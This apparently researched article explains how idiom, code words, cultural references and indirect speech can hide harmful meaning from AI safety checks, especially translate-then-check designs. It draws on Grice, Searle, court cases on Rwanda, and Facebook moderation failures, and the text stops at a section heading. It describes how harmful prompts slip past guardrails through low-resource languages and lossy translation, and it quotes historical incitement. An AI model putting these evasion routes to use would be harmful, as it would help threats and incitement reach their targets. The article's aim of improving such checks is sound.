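# Harmful meaning that literal translation hides: idiom, cultural reference and indirect speech in AI safety checks

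## How can a sentence be harmless word for word and harmful to its audience?

A sentence has a literal meaning, which is what its words say in their ordinary senses, and an intended meaning, which is what the speaker wants the audience to understand. The two are usually the same. When they differ, the words can be harmless while the audience takes the sentence as an order to hurt someone. AI developers use safety checks, meaning training and filters that should keep a language model from helping with threats, incitement or violence, but a check that goes by the literal meaning can pass such a sentence. The risk is greater if the check works from a translation, because a translator can translate every word and still lose the intended meaning.

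The French sentence *Il a cassé sa pipe* is a mild example. It literally translates as "He broke his pipe", but a French listener will normally take it to mean that he died. Each word of the English version is correct, yet an English reader would think the sentence is about a broken pipe.

### Four ways the meanings come apart

The pipe sentence contains an idiom, a fixed expression whose meaning nobody can work out from its separate words. Listeners understand it through a convention that nearly every French speaker shares. A dictionary of phrases can list that convention, which probably makes idiom the easiest of the four cases to handle. It is still not trivial, because the same sentence can describe someone actually breaking a pipe. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) discusses the English sentence "He is in the grip of a vice", which can describe a man with a bad habit or a man with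 his hand caught in a workshop clamp. A hearer who knows English can recognize both readings but needs the context to tell which one applies. A translator into German has to choose between them, since German has one word for the habit and another for the tool.

A code word is an ordinary word that a particular group uses to mean something else, often to hide that meaning from outsiders. Even a fluent speaker of the language may not know the group's usage. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "banana", which people in South-East Asia use to disparage someone of Asian descent whom they see as having taken on Western values, because the fruit is yellow outside and white inside. A dictionary entry for the fruit would not reveal the insult. Knowing the group's usage may not be enough either, because meaning can also depend on the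 setting. The same paper describes a vulgar Chinese word that is a swear word in one setting and praise for remarkable talent in another.

Euphemisms work in much the same way, except that the speaker usually wants to spare feelings and most adults know the code. A vet who "put the dog to sleep" killed it. A true code word, by contrast, is meant to keep some listeners from understanding. Grice gives the example of two adults talking in front of a child. One is deliberately obscure, "though not too obscure", hoping that the other adult will understand and the child will not. The other adult also infers from the obscurity that the matter should go no further. A safety check is in the same position as the child, since it receives the words but can miss what the speaker means by them.

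A cultural reference depends on a memory or a part of daily life that speaker and audience share. In an example from the lecture slides *Pragmatics and Discourse*, one person asks the time and another replies that the milkman has come. The reply gives a rough idea of the time only to someone who knows that the milkman comes at half past six. References to historical events work the same way. "I hope the minister meets his Waterloo" expresses a wish for a politician's final defeat, but a reader who knows Waterloo only as a London railway station could think it refers to a travel plan. If speaker and audience share the memory of a massacre, naming the town and the year may be enough to call for another one. Some of the gravest cases come from wartime speech.

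A harmless-looking sentence can also be an indirect speech act, an utterance that does one thing, such as ordering or threatening, in the form of another, such as a question or a remark. "It would be a pity if something happened to your shop" is, word for word, an expression of sympathy. An insurance agent may mean it that way, but from a man who collects protection money it is a threat. The shopkeeper could not tell this from the words alone. She recognises the threat because she knows who he is and what happened to the shop next door.

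### Grice: what a speaker says and what he implicates

Grice gave the standard account of how listeners work out what a speaker means from the words used. He separates what a speaker *says*, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker *implicates*, his term for implying, suggesting or meaning something beyond them. The implied content is called an implicature.

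In Grice's first example, A asks B how their friend C is getting on in his new job at a bank. B replies that he thinks C is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. With the last remark, B has said only that C has not been to prison, but he could be implying that C is the sort of man who yields to the temptations of bank work.

Grice explains the step by assuming that people who talk to each other normally cooperate. Each contributes what the purpose of the conversation requires at that stage, which he calls the Cooperative Principle. Under it he puts more specific maxims in four groups:

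- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose needs, and no more.
- Quality: say nothing you believe false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Implicatures often arise when a speaker breaks a maxim so openly that he cannot be trying to mislead. A can reason as follows. The remark about prison looks irrelevant, yet B shows no sign of having stopped cooperating. The remark would be relevant if B thinks C is potentially dishonest. B knows that A can work this out and has done nothing to prevent it, so B means A to think that C is potentially dishonest. Most listeners reach this conclusion instantly, without visible reasoning, but Grice insists that such an argument must be available. Otherwise, the implication is part of the conventional meaning of the words.

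Grice lists five things a hearer relies on to work out what a speaker implies: the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to; the Cooperative Principle and its maxims; the context; other background knowledge; and the fact that both parties have all of this and know or assume that they do. An AI check that receives one translated sentence gets the first, though translation may have distorted it. Training on large amounts of conversation may supply something like the second. The check mostly lacks the other three, which the speaker and audience share.

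Grice also argues that when an implicature does not depend on how something is phrased, saying the same thing in other words will carry it too. If this holds across languages, which is a natural extension of his point, a faithful translation should preserve many implicatures. The remark about prison, for example, is just as snide in Polish. Some hidden harm therefore survives translation, and a check that misses it does so because it lacks the background knowledge to recognize it.

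Idioms, puns and code words are different, because they depend on particular words. Grice retells the story of a British general who captured Sind and reported it with the single Latin word *Peccavi*, "I have sinned". The reader has to translate the Latin into English to get the pun on "I have Sind", and a French translation would lose the pun and leave only the confession.

### Searle: a request in the form of a question

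Grice framed his maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, but he conceded that the scheme needed widening to cover "influencing or directing the actions of others", which is the use that matters for incitement and threats. John Searle's *Indirect Speech Acts* (1975) deals with speakers who mean what they say and also mean something more. Someone who says "I want you to do it" states his own wish, but chiefly he is making a request. An abstract from the publisher John Benjamins calls the request the primary act and the statement the secondary act through which the speaker performs it. It adds that the sentence keeps its meaning and that everything extra is the speaker's meaning. A check that looks for harm only in the sentence can therefore miss harm in what the speaker means.

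Searle's stock example is "Can you pass the salt?". His explanation starts from the conditions a request has to meet, which *Pragmatics Indirect Speech Acts PHD* (University of Mosul, 2025) reproduces: the hearer is able to do the act, the speaker wants it done, the speaker speaks of a future act by the hearer, and the utterance counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do it. Someone who asks whether the hearer can pass the salt is therefore asking about the first condition.

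The general pattern of inference, in the summary on AU Study Blog (2011), begins with the facts of the conversation, adds the assumption of cooperation and then the relevant background, and goes on from there if the result makes no sense as it stands. Applied to the salt, with the conditions above, the hearer's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Someone at the dinner table has asked whether I am able to pass the salt.
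2. I assume that he is cooperating, so his question has some point.
3. The salt is next to my plate, my arms work, and he can see both.
4. He therefore already knows that the answer is yes, and a dinner is an unlikely place for research into my reach.
5. As a mere question his utterance would be idle, so he is probably doing something else as well.
6. My being able to pass the salt is a condition for his requesting it, and people at dinner commonly want salt.
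7. I can think of no other purpose that fits as well. He is asking me to pass the salt.

The listener infers most of the unstated meaning in steps 3 and 4, and neither step depends on anything in the sentence. If a physiotherapist asks the same question of a patient with an injured shoulder, the physiotherapist doesn't know the answer and has a reason to want it, so the inference stops at step 4. The visitor in the shop relies on the same kind of inference. His sympathy is pointless unless he has some reason to expect a fire, and the only reason the shopkeeper can think of is that the visitor might cause one.

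A system could learn "Can you" as a pattern because it is a routine way to make requests, but other indirect acts have no routine form. Searle also considers a friend who answers "Let's go to the movie tonight" with "I have to study for an exam". According to Cultural Studies Now (2018), he needs ten steps to show that this is a refusal. No list of phrases that mean "no" would include it, and each different excuse would need its own entry.

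### Deniability

A speaker who has only hinted at something can claim to have meant just the literal words. Three properties that Grice ascribes to implicatures explain much of this deniability, though he did not set out to explain it.

An implicature is not part of what the speaker said, so the statement can be true while the implication is false. The speaker can also cancel the implicature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of a speaker who seems to cast doubt on whether he sees something red, then adds that he does not mean to imply any doubt. An implicature is also often indeterminate. Several explanations might make sense of the remark, and the list of them may be open-ended, so nobody can prove that the speaker had a particular one in mind.

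The visitor to the shop can use all of this in bad faith. He can insist that it really would be a pity if something happened, and that he was only thinking of the wiring. The shopkeeper will not believe him, but a third party who has only the transcript is less able to reject the excuse. A literal English translation in effect gives that reader only the innocent meaning the visitor claims.

How easily a speaker can deny the hidden meaning depends on the form it takes. A Frenchman who says that a neighbour *a cassé sa pipe* can hardly claim to have meant a literal pipe, because the idiom is too well known. A code word protects its user until outsiders learn it, which gives the group a reason to pick another. An indirect threat, like the remark about the shop, is the easiest to deny, because other people, such as insurance agents, say similar things and mean them literally. For the same reason,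 a check cannot simply flag every sentence that might carry a threat. That would lower its miss rate, the share of harmful cases that it passes as safe, but raise its false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags as harmful.

### Weak languages and ciphers are different problems

Hidden meaning is easily confused with a simpler failure, in which a system handles a whole language badly. Yong and colleagues cite several studies in which commercial language models answered prompts in other languages with harmful content they would have withheld in English. They also reprint harmlessness scores, where higher is safer, from a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, scored 94.0 in English and 18.4 in Bengali, while ChatGPT scored 99.0 in English and 62.6 in Bengali. These models are old, so their scores are little guide to current ones, but they illustrate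 the failure. A harmful request can be explicit in Bengali and still get through. An accurate English translation would expose it, so translation is a plausible remedy. With an idiom or a code word, however, a literal translation may itself hide the harm.

Hidden meaning also differs from ciphers and altered spelling. Text with scrambled letters, or with digits in place of letters, looks odd, and a reader who undoes the change finds the harmful request in plain words. The sentences discussed here are fluent and correctly spelled, so there is nothing to decode, and looking up each word separately would not reveal the harm.

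One can tell the cases apart by imagining a perfect word-for-word translation into plain English. If the harm is visible in that translation, the problem was the language or the encoding; if the English still looks innocent, the problem was one of the four gaps above. Real cases can involve both. A threatening idiom in a language that the model barely knows may get through for either reason, and one cannot tell which from a single low safety score for that language.

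### Where an AI system checks text

Systems built on language models check text in three main places, and many systems use more than one of them.

The first check is the model itself, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. It receives the user's original text and the earlier conversation, so in principle it has more of the information on Grice's list than any other check. It is less clear how far the safety training extends beyond English. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranking models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five reports described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers) in several languages.

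A guard model is a separate model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. It may run before a request reaches the main model, after the main model has written an answer, or both. When it labels text in the original language, the check is direct. A guard model that receives a single message without the surrounding conversation lacks most of what the shopkeeper knew.

The third design is translate-then-check. The system translates the text, usually into English, and then a guard model or simpler filter judges only the translation. This is practical because one English check can serve every language the translator covers. However, the check depends on the translator, and translation systems do lose idioms. The French idiom *Il a cassé sa pipe* means "He died", but if the translator writes "He broke his pipe", the check receives only a sentence about a pipe, without the original French.

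## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

It has, with worse results than a wrong label on a test prompt. The cases below come from courts, a police force and Facebook. None involves an AI assistant, so they don't show how often current language models make this mistake, but they do show in detail how a literal reading goes wrong and how much evidence people needed to correct it. Literal readings let some calls to violence through and made a greeting and a protest slogan look like threats.

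### Rwanda: ordinary words in 1994

In 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda set out to destroy the Tutsi minority. The United Nations created the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) to try those responsible. One of its first defendants was Jean-Paul Akayesu, the bourgmestre, roughly the mayor, of the commune of Taba. Over 90% of the Rwandan witnesses at the tribunal chose to testify in their mother tongue, Kinyarwanda, according to *Sociolinguistic Challenges of Prosecuting Rape as Genocide at the ICTR*. The judges did not speak it. In the *Akayesu Judgment*, they explain that interpreters put most of the testimony into French and then from French into English, with "obvious risks of misunderstandings" in the English version. The judges relied on the French where the French and English transcripts differed, and printed the Kinyarwanda when a finding depended on particular words.

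The court was in effect running translate-then-check with two translation steps, and it did not trust the output for the words that mattered most. For those it turned to a linguist, Mathias Ruzindana, who testified that one has to place Kinyarwanda expressions "contextually, both in time and in space" to know what they mean. He had studied Rwandan newspapers and cassettes of RTLM, a radio station that he considered anti-Tutsi, and he drew on his own experience of the conflict. The judges' findings on four terms, which rest largely on his testimony, come to this:

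| Term | Older or everyday meaning | Further meaning by 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| *Inyenzi* | cockroach | Tutsi rebels, as a term of abuse |
| *Inkotanyi* | a 19th-century king's warrior group | the rebel army, its supporters, sometimes Tutsi in general |
| *Ibyitso* | accomplices | Tutsi in general |
| *gutera* | to attack, to work | to kill |

A dictionary could list the middle column, but the right-hand column depends on Rwandan history. During the revolution of 1959 many Tutsi fled the country, and in the 1960s some returned to raid it at night and left by morning. Rwandans compared these raiders to cockroaches. When the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel movement of Tutsi exiles, attacked in 1990, people took its fighters for the raiders' children. The extremist magazine *Kangura* then ran an article under the heading "The cockroach begets another cockroach and not a butterfly". Read literally,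 the heading is a correct but odd remark about insects, but readers who remembered the raids understood it to mean that the enemy's children would be enemies too.

The editor of *Kangura* himself wrote in 1993 that when the war started, Hutu either talked openly about the Tutsi or referred to them "indirectly, calling them Ibyitso". Courts rarely have such a clear written explanation of a code word from someone who used it.

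The verb *gutera* is the hardest of the four for an outsider because one of its everyday meanings is to work. The name of the ruling party's youth movement, Interahamwe, joins a noun from *gutera* to the word for "together". The judges found that, depending on the context, the name could mean to work together, to attack together or to kill together. They also describe *umuganda*, a programme that required people to give half a day a week to communal projects such as building schools and repairing roads, so a Rwandan official had ordinary reasons to call people out to work. In 1994, a translator could therefore have written "work", a correct dictionary meaning, where the speaker meant killing.

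Speakers sometimes relied on a cultural reference rather than a code word. One witness testified that killers threw Tutsi into the Nyabarongo river, which flows towards the Nile, and told them to "meet their parents in Abyssinia". Translated literally, the phrase is a wish for a family reunion. It refers to the claim that the Tutsi came from Ethiopia and ought to go back there, and the drownings made the meaning clear.

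The judges also had to deal with euphemism in the testimony. Witnesses used four expressions that the interpreters translated as "rape". One resembles the English "to sleep with", and another means to take anything by force. Akayesu objected when the interpreters gave one witness's words as "They began to rape them", and it emerged that she had said "they had their way with them". The judges went through the references with the court's interpreters. They noted that her phrase was the one of the four most closely connected with force, and they accepted as accurate the translations that gave the intended meaning instead of the literal one.

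Many witnesses were reluctant to tell the court that *inyenzi* means cockroach, although the judges came to realize that any Rwandan knows what the word means. Ruzindana explained that Rwandans often answer delicate questions indirectly. A developer who hires native speakers to explain slurs and threats might meet the same reluctance.

### One speech, two Canadian courts

The Akayesu judges quote a line from a speech that Léon Mugesera, a Rwandan politician, gave on 22 November 1992: "Don't call them Inkotanyi, they are true Inyenzi". He was asking his audience to replace "Inkotanyi", a name that warriors had once borne with pride, with "Inyenzi", the word for cockroach. He fled soon afterwards, and Canada admitted him and his family in 1993. According to the summary of the Supreme Court of Canada's *Mugesera et al. v. Canada (Ministre de la Citoyenneté et de l'Immigration)* (2005), the Canadian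 government later tried to deport them, arguing in part that the speech was an incitement.

The people who judged the speech used different translations of it. An international commission of inquiry had relied on one. The appeal division of Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board accepted another, according to the headnote of the Federal Court of Appeal's *Mugesera c. Canada (Ministre de la Citoyenneté et de l'Immigration)* (2003). That court decided for Mugesera, but the Supreme Court decided against him two years later.

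An angry opinion piece, Bangor Daily News' *preventing genocide* (2012), quotes some of the lines at issue. Mugesera had asked "Why do they not exterminate all of them?" and had told his listeners that any person whose throat they spared "is the one who will cut your neck". These lines are hardly veiled, but neither is an explicit instruction. The first is a question, and the second is a warning about what somebody else will do. The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that these words and others, spoken at a time of ethnic violence, counselled murder.

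Both courts reproduced the same text of the speech, which had been translated from Kinyarwanda into French and then into English. The parties disputed the choice of translation, but a better one would not have removed the disagreement between the courts, because two panels of senior judges read the same words and reached opposite conclusions. Anyone who hopes to collect "correct" labels for training a guard model could likewise find that qualified labellers disagree about the same text.

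### Myanmar: a call to kill becomes a rainbow

The best-known example is a mistranslation by Facebook. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) describes a Burmese post from August 2017 that told readers to "Kill all the kalars that you see in Myanmar" and to leave none alive. *Kalar* is a slur for the Rohingya, a Muslim minority of whom some 700,000 had fled military operations and ethnic violence by the time of the report. Facebook's automatic English translation of the post read "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

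The Burmese was explicit, and any competent translation would have exposed its meaning, so this is a case of weak handling of a whole language rather than of hidden meaning. It proves that a translation system can turn a call for mass murder into a fluent and slightly whimsical English sentence. A check that received only the English would have had nothing to flag, and no garbled words to suggest a translation error. The case doesn't prove that a safety check passed the rainbow sentence, because Facebook told Reuters that it used a different system to detect hate speech. Facebook switched off the Burmese translation feature on 28 August 2018, and its spokeswoman gave the article as one of the reasons, as The Fiji Times reported.

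Reuters also found problems with Facebook's other ways of checking posts. A company official acknowledged that its automated systems had difficulty with Burmese script because of how the fonts often appeared on screen. In early 2015, only two people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese, and before that most reviewers of Burmese content worked in English. Chris Tun, a consultant whom the Myanmar government had asked to contact the company, recalled, "We had to translate it into English for them." The reporters and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley's law school collected more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Muslims that were still on the site in August 2018. The ones Reuters quotes are blunt and include calls to burn people or feed them to pigs. Most of the failure can be explained without idioms or code words.

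The problem in Myanmar continues. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) describes a year of monitoring Facebook, Telegram and TikTok, in which the group identified 612 posts with actionable hate speech and assessed 232 from Facebook in detail. These are posts the monitors happened to find, so one cannot calculate a miss rate from them.

### Croatia: forty reviews and no explicit comparison

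Facebook reviewers who spoke Croatian still allowed a post that later reached the Oversight Board, a body that Facebook's owner, Meta, set up to review its content decisions. According to the Board's *Knin cartoon* decision, a Croatian news page posted an edited version of Disney's *The Pied Piper* in December 2021. In this version, rats overrun a city and persecute its people until a piper lures the rats into a tractor. The tractor disappears, and everyone lives happily ever after. Meta translated the caption as "The Player from Čavoglave and the rats from Knin."

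Neither the caption nor the video names an ethnic group. To someone who knows nothing about Croatia it is a children's story with the place names changed and, for some reason, a tractor. A Croatian or Serb viewer would know rather more:

- Knin was the capital of a self-declared Serb state in Croatia during the war of the 1990s. Croatian forces retook it in 1995 in Operation Storm, which reportedly led to the displacement, execution and disappearance of Serb civilians.
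- Some of the Serbs fled on tractors, and people have since used tractors to taunt and threaten them.
- Čavoglave is the home village of a singer whose band is known for an anti-Serb song from the war.
- The song that the rats sing in the video commemorates a Serb leader from the Second World War.

The rats are therefore the Serbs of Knin, and the happy ending is their expulsion.

Users reported the video 397 times. Meta counted about 40 decisions by human reviewers, all Croatian speakers, who found no violation each time. None of them escalated the video to the specialist teams that are allowed to consider intent and context. After enough such decisions, an automated system began rejecting further reports without a new review, even though the many complaints were good evidence of how the audience understood the video.

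It seems unlikely that 40 reviews by Croatian speakers all failed because none of the reviewers had heard of Operation Storm. Meta instructed its reviewers to apply the letter of the rules and not to evaluate intent, to keep decisions consistent. The Board inferred from the pattern of decisions that the reviewers took the hate speech rule to require an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. This fits with what happened at Meta's head office, where the policy team first found that the video broke only the "spirit" of the rule and later that it broke the letter too. If the inference is right, a check can miss the harm even when reviewers know both the original language and the background, because they are instructed to ignore what they know.

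Meta continued to deny that the video was a threat. It wanted "a more overt connection" between the rats and the violent displacement of Serbs. The Board replied that the tractor was that connection, and that "threats can be conveyed by metaphor no less effectively than by direct statements". It relied on the history, the users' reports and the comments, in which viewers clearly treated the rats as Serbs. The Board did not expect the video to cause imminent harm, but said that a company may remove speech that a state would have no right to punish, so a criminal court that understood the cartoon in the same way might still have allowed it.

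### A greeting, a slogan and a title

In the next three cases, the literal reading was the violent one. On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself smiling next to a bulldozer, with a coffee and a cigarette, in the settlement where he was working. His caption was an Arabic morning greeting. Facebook translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to the Haaretz report quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement, a police spokeswoman confirmed in Magid's *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (2017). No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, according to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017). The police discovered the mistake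 while questioning him and let him go.

Facebook admitted that its translation systems had made an error, in a statement quoted in The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates ‘Good Morning’ As ‘Attack Them’*, but nobody outside the company has established how the error arose. Readers of Language Log who know Arabic offered several theories. Some thought the software had swapped a letter and read the word as "slaughter" or "hurt". Another pointed to a rare dictionary sense of the same verb, "to attack by morning". He also explained that the caption literally means "may He make them spend the morning" and seems to be short for a common blessing. If so, the greeting was a shortened idiom, which might be part of why the software mistranslated it.

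Context made this mistake worse. Attackers had used bulldozers before, and Magid reports that the police combined the false translation with the picture and assumed that the man was planning an attack. Without the false translation, a bulldozer behind a construction worker would have been unremarkable. An automatic check given a mistranslation along with a photograph or an account history could make the same mistake, and with more confidence than if it had the sentence alone.

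The Farsi slogan *marg bar Khamenei* presents a different difficulty, because the literal translation of *marg bar*, "death to", is correct. In July 2022 a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, with a caption that applied the phrase to him and to the "anti-women Islamic government". A reviewer removed the post as a threat, and Meta restricted the user's account for up to 30 days. According to the Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023), the reviewer had followed Meta's internal guidance. Meta restored the post more than a month after it appeared. It still thought the post had broken the rule, but made an exception because the post was newsworthy. By then the government's "National Day of Hijab and Chastity", around which critics usually organise protests, had passed.

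The Board found that the post needed no exception because it was not a threat. In Iranian protests, *marg bar* commonly means "down with". Public comments and the Board's experts confirmed that people were using the slogan widely and that protesters had chanted it in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021.

The Board rejected any universal rule that *marg bar* should be translated as "down with". It held that "marg bar Salman Rushdie" is not comparable, because an Iranian fatwa calls for the novelist's death and he had recently survived an attempt on his life. The grammar is identical, and only the circumstances of the person named differ. The Board also did not think that Farsi usage could excuse similar words in English. Politicians were clearly at risk during the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and English speakers do not generally use "death to" as a political slogan.

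Meta made this error part of its policy on the Arabic word *shaheed*, which is usually translated as "martyr". Because it treated "martyr" as praise, it removed any post, even a news report, that used *shaheed* for someone on its list of dangerous individuals and organisations. Meta said the word probably led to more removals under its content rules than any other word or phrase. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) explains that Arabic speakers also use it for people who die serving their country, and for unexpected victims of political violence or natural disaster. In some Muslim communities it is a given name. Meta conceded that "martyr" is not an adequate translation and that it had been removing posts that didn't praise anyone.

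The rule suited a company with so many posts to check, because software can find a word much more easily than it can find praise. The Board recommended that Meta remove such posts only if they break another rule or come with one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon; a statement of intent to use or carry a weapon, or advocacy of doing so; or a reference to an attack that is on Meta's list. Exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation would still apply. Software could plausibly detect the three signals, but it would presumably miss a supporter who praises a killer without any of them. The Board's opinion gives no measured false alarm rate for either the old rule or the recommended one.

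### How courts and the Board established the meaning

Ruzindana told the ICTR that decoding an indirect answer requires knowing the context, the speech community, the relation between speaker and listener, and the subject. His list is close to Grice's, and the later cases partly show how people gather this information in practice.

Some of the information a check needs is about the speaker. The Board learned from experts that the page with the rat cartoon was known for anti-Serb sentiment and had over 50,000 followers, whereas the Iranian post appeared in a group that described itself as supporting freedom for Iran. A platform already has much of this information and could pass it to a check. The developer of an AI assistant often has less to pass on, perhaps only a conversation with an anonymous user who may be quoting, translating or writing a novel.

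Evidence from the audience usually comes too late for a safety check to use. The comments under the cartoon helped to show that viewers understood it, but they existed only because Facebook had already published it. A check that runs before publication, or before a model answers, would have to predict such reactions.

Dates and events are easier to supply, but they can just as easily be left out. Rushdie was attacked in August 2022, so the training text of a model that learned only from earlier sources would cover the fatwa but not the attack. The Canadian judges, by contrast, read Mugesera's 1992 speech knowing what happened in 1994, which a moderator in November 1992 could not have known. Their hindsight makes the court records valuable as examples, but it also makes the right answer look more obvious than it was at the time.

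Expert testimony is the most expensive item. For the cartoon alone, the Board commissioned research from a University of Gothenburg institute that draws on more than 50 social scientists and over 3,200 country experts, and hired two other firms, one for advice and one for linguistic help. Mugesera's fight against deportation lasted 17 years, according to the Bangor Daily News. Former content monitors told Reuters that they had often judged 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes with a few seconds for each. Facebook replied that it set no quota and encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed.

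## What does translation lose, and at which step?

The invented French message *Ton frère va casser sa pipe ce soir* translates word for word as "Your brother is going to break his pipe this evening", but *casser sa pipe* is an idiom for dying. If the sender has a quarrel with the brother, the message is a threat.

A translate-then-check system has to identify the language, choose a sense for each word, translate any fixed expressions and choose a tone. It then passes the English sentence to a classifier for a verdict, often without information about the speaker or the rest of the conversation. A modern translation model chooses words, idiom and tone together, so these steps are categories for sorting errors rather than separate programs. Any step can lose part of the meaning, and later steps can't reliably restore it without the French original.

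### Language and word sense

A complete French sentence is easy to identify, but a two-word message contains much less evidence of its language, and *pipe* is also an English word. If the system labels the message as English, it skips translation and passes French to the English classifier. If it picks a related language instead, the translator may produce a fluent sentence about something else. Messages that mix languages have no single correct label, which makes Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, hard to identify. Much of its vocabulary is English, yet *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) treats it as a language that needs translating. A program that labels Singlish as English would not translate it.

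Once the system has the right language, it can still choose the wrong sense of a word. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, a study from Stanford, asked native speakers to rate the Bengali, Chinese and Thai versions of harmful English test prompts. Some of the translations had lost the harm:

| English wording | What the translation means | Language |
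|---|---|---|
| "hot-wire" a car | heat or warm a car | Bengali |
| "drugs" (to sell) | medicine | Bengali |
| "roofie" a drink (to spike it) | secretly drink someone else's drink | Chinese |
| "nuke" a country | let a country build nuclear weapons | Bengali |

The Bengali translation of "drugs" uses the wrong sense of the word, because English uses "drugs" for both medicines and illegal drugs, and the translation means medicines. "Hot-wire" and "roofie" are slang for crimes, but the first is translated as car maintenance and the second as bad manners. The "nuke" example still mentions nuclear weapons, so a check might well flag it, though for the wrong reason.

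All of these translations are from English into other languages, but a translate-then-check system translates into English. The examples show that a fluent translation can be about the wrong thing, but they don't measure how often this happens in translation into English. They may also come from work that was careful by the field's standards. The prompts belong to a set whose makers claimed native translation, and the raters still judged 40 of 945 versions poor or unintelligible.

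### Fixed expressions

For the message about the brother, how the idiom is translated matters most. Both "kick the bucket" and "die" would convey that the message is about death, but the literal "break his pipe" would not.

Translating idioms literally is an old problem. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) recall in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* that a researcher in 1952 used idioms as proof that machine translation was impossible. As late as 2019, a guide for academics advised removing idioms from a text before machine translation.

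Systems built only for translation still have trouble with idioms. *It's Not a Walk in the Park!* (2025) compares how such systems translate news and idioms from Russian and German into English. They translated the news mostly correctly but translated a high proportion of the idioms literally. Systems that translated from speech did worse than those that translated from text. A test on news, a common way to assess a translator, would have missed most of the problem.

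Large language models do better, but not well enough to rely on. In *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation*, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) had nine systems translate 100 Chinese texts containing idioms into English. The texts came in equal numbers from news, the wider web, Wikipedia and social media, and three native Chinese speakers judged each translation. GPT-4, the best system, made an error in 28% of cases. Two others, Alma and mT0, produced good translations less than a quarter of the time for nearly every type of source.

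Translation quality depended heavily on the kind of text. More than 80% of GPT-4 and GPT-4o's translations of news were good, compared with about 60% for social media and 50% for the web. Google Translate translated 36% of the social media cases literally, which would be nine of 25 texts. These numbers are small, but the pattern is bad for a safety check because threats are more likely to appear in posts and messages than in news reports.

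Besides literal translations of idioms, the annotators found wrong meanings, partial translations and omissions. In one case, a Chinese report of a flight to Pretoria mentioned four passengers and a snake, which it described with an idiom for an uninvited guest. The English version omitted the idiom and counted the snake among the passengers. An omission can be worse for a check than a clumsy literal translation, because a reader might at least notice that "break his pipe this evening" is odd.

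In another translation from the same collection, oil tycoons stab the dollar again while "Xiang Zhuang's sword dance is aimed at Pei Gong". Chinese readers know the story of a banquet in 206 BC at which Xiang Zhuang performed a sword dance as cover for an attempt to kill a rival, the Duke of Pei (Pei Gong). The expression therefore means that someone's apparent purpose conceals a hostile one. The translation omits no words, but an English classifier receives only the names and the dance, without the plot to kill the duke, unless its training included the story.

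*G-IdiomAlign* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on a different task. Each model had to pick an idiom's equivalent in another language from four options, one of which was a word-for-word translation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, scoring about 65%, compared with 25% for guessing. With English as the target language, it and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 both scored about 67%. Across the models, the word-for-word option was the most common wrong choice, particularly when the target language had less training text.

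These scores don't measure how often a safety check would miss harmful meaning. The idioms came without context, which makes the task harder than translating a message, but each had only one listed meaning, which makes it easier. A safety check also doesn't need a matching English idiom, since "die" works as well as "kick the bucket". None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026, which probably know more idioms. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the models tested lean towards literal translation and do worst on informal text, where a check most needs them.

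### Quality scores can favour the literal version

A developer might try to catch bad translations by scoring them automatically and sending the low-scoring ones to a person. Suitable scorers compare the translation with the original, without a reference translation. Marmonier and colleagues tested whether such scorers can identify a good translation of an idiom.

The researchers wrote 163 English sentences with idioms, each with one literal and one idiomatic translation, spread over nine languages. For example, in the literal Spanish translation of "I started to smell a rat", the speaker smells a rodent, while in the idiomatic one something smells of burning. The researchers divided each scorer's average mark for the literal translations by its average mark for the idiomatic ones. A ratio above 1 means the scorer gave the literal translations higher marks on average.

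CometKiwi, a widely used scorer from 2022, came out above 1 in all nine languages, from 1.07 in Chinese to 1.45 in Greek. A larger successor did so in eight. Only three of the 21 systems consistently scored the idiomatic translations higher. Two were versions of a scorer called MetricX-24-Hybrid, and the third was Gemma-4-31B, a general language model prompted to act as a judge. With most of the others, a developer who kept the higher-scoring of two translations would, at least in some languages, tend to keep the literal one.

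This test also uses translations from English into other languages. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence for the other direction by comparing scores with human ratings of Chinese-to-English translations. CometKiwi's correlation with the ratings of whole translations was 0.15, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. A large MetricX scorer from 2024 reached only 0.09, although the MetricX series did well for Marmonier and colleagues. A scorer that does well on translations from English apparently won't necessarily do well on translations into English.

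The problem also affects safety research. Zhang and colleagues used CometKiwi, alongside native speakers, to measure translation quality. A good average score from a tool like CometKiwi is weak evidence that the idioms kept their meaning.

### Tone, insults and refusals

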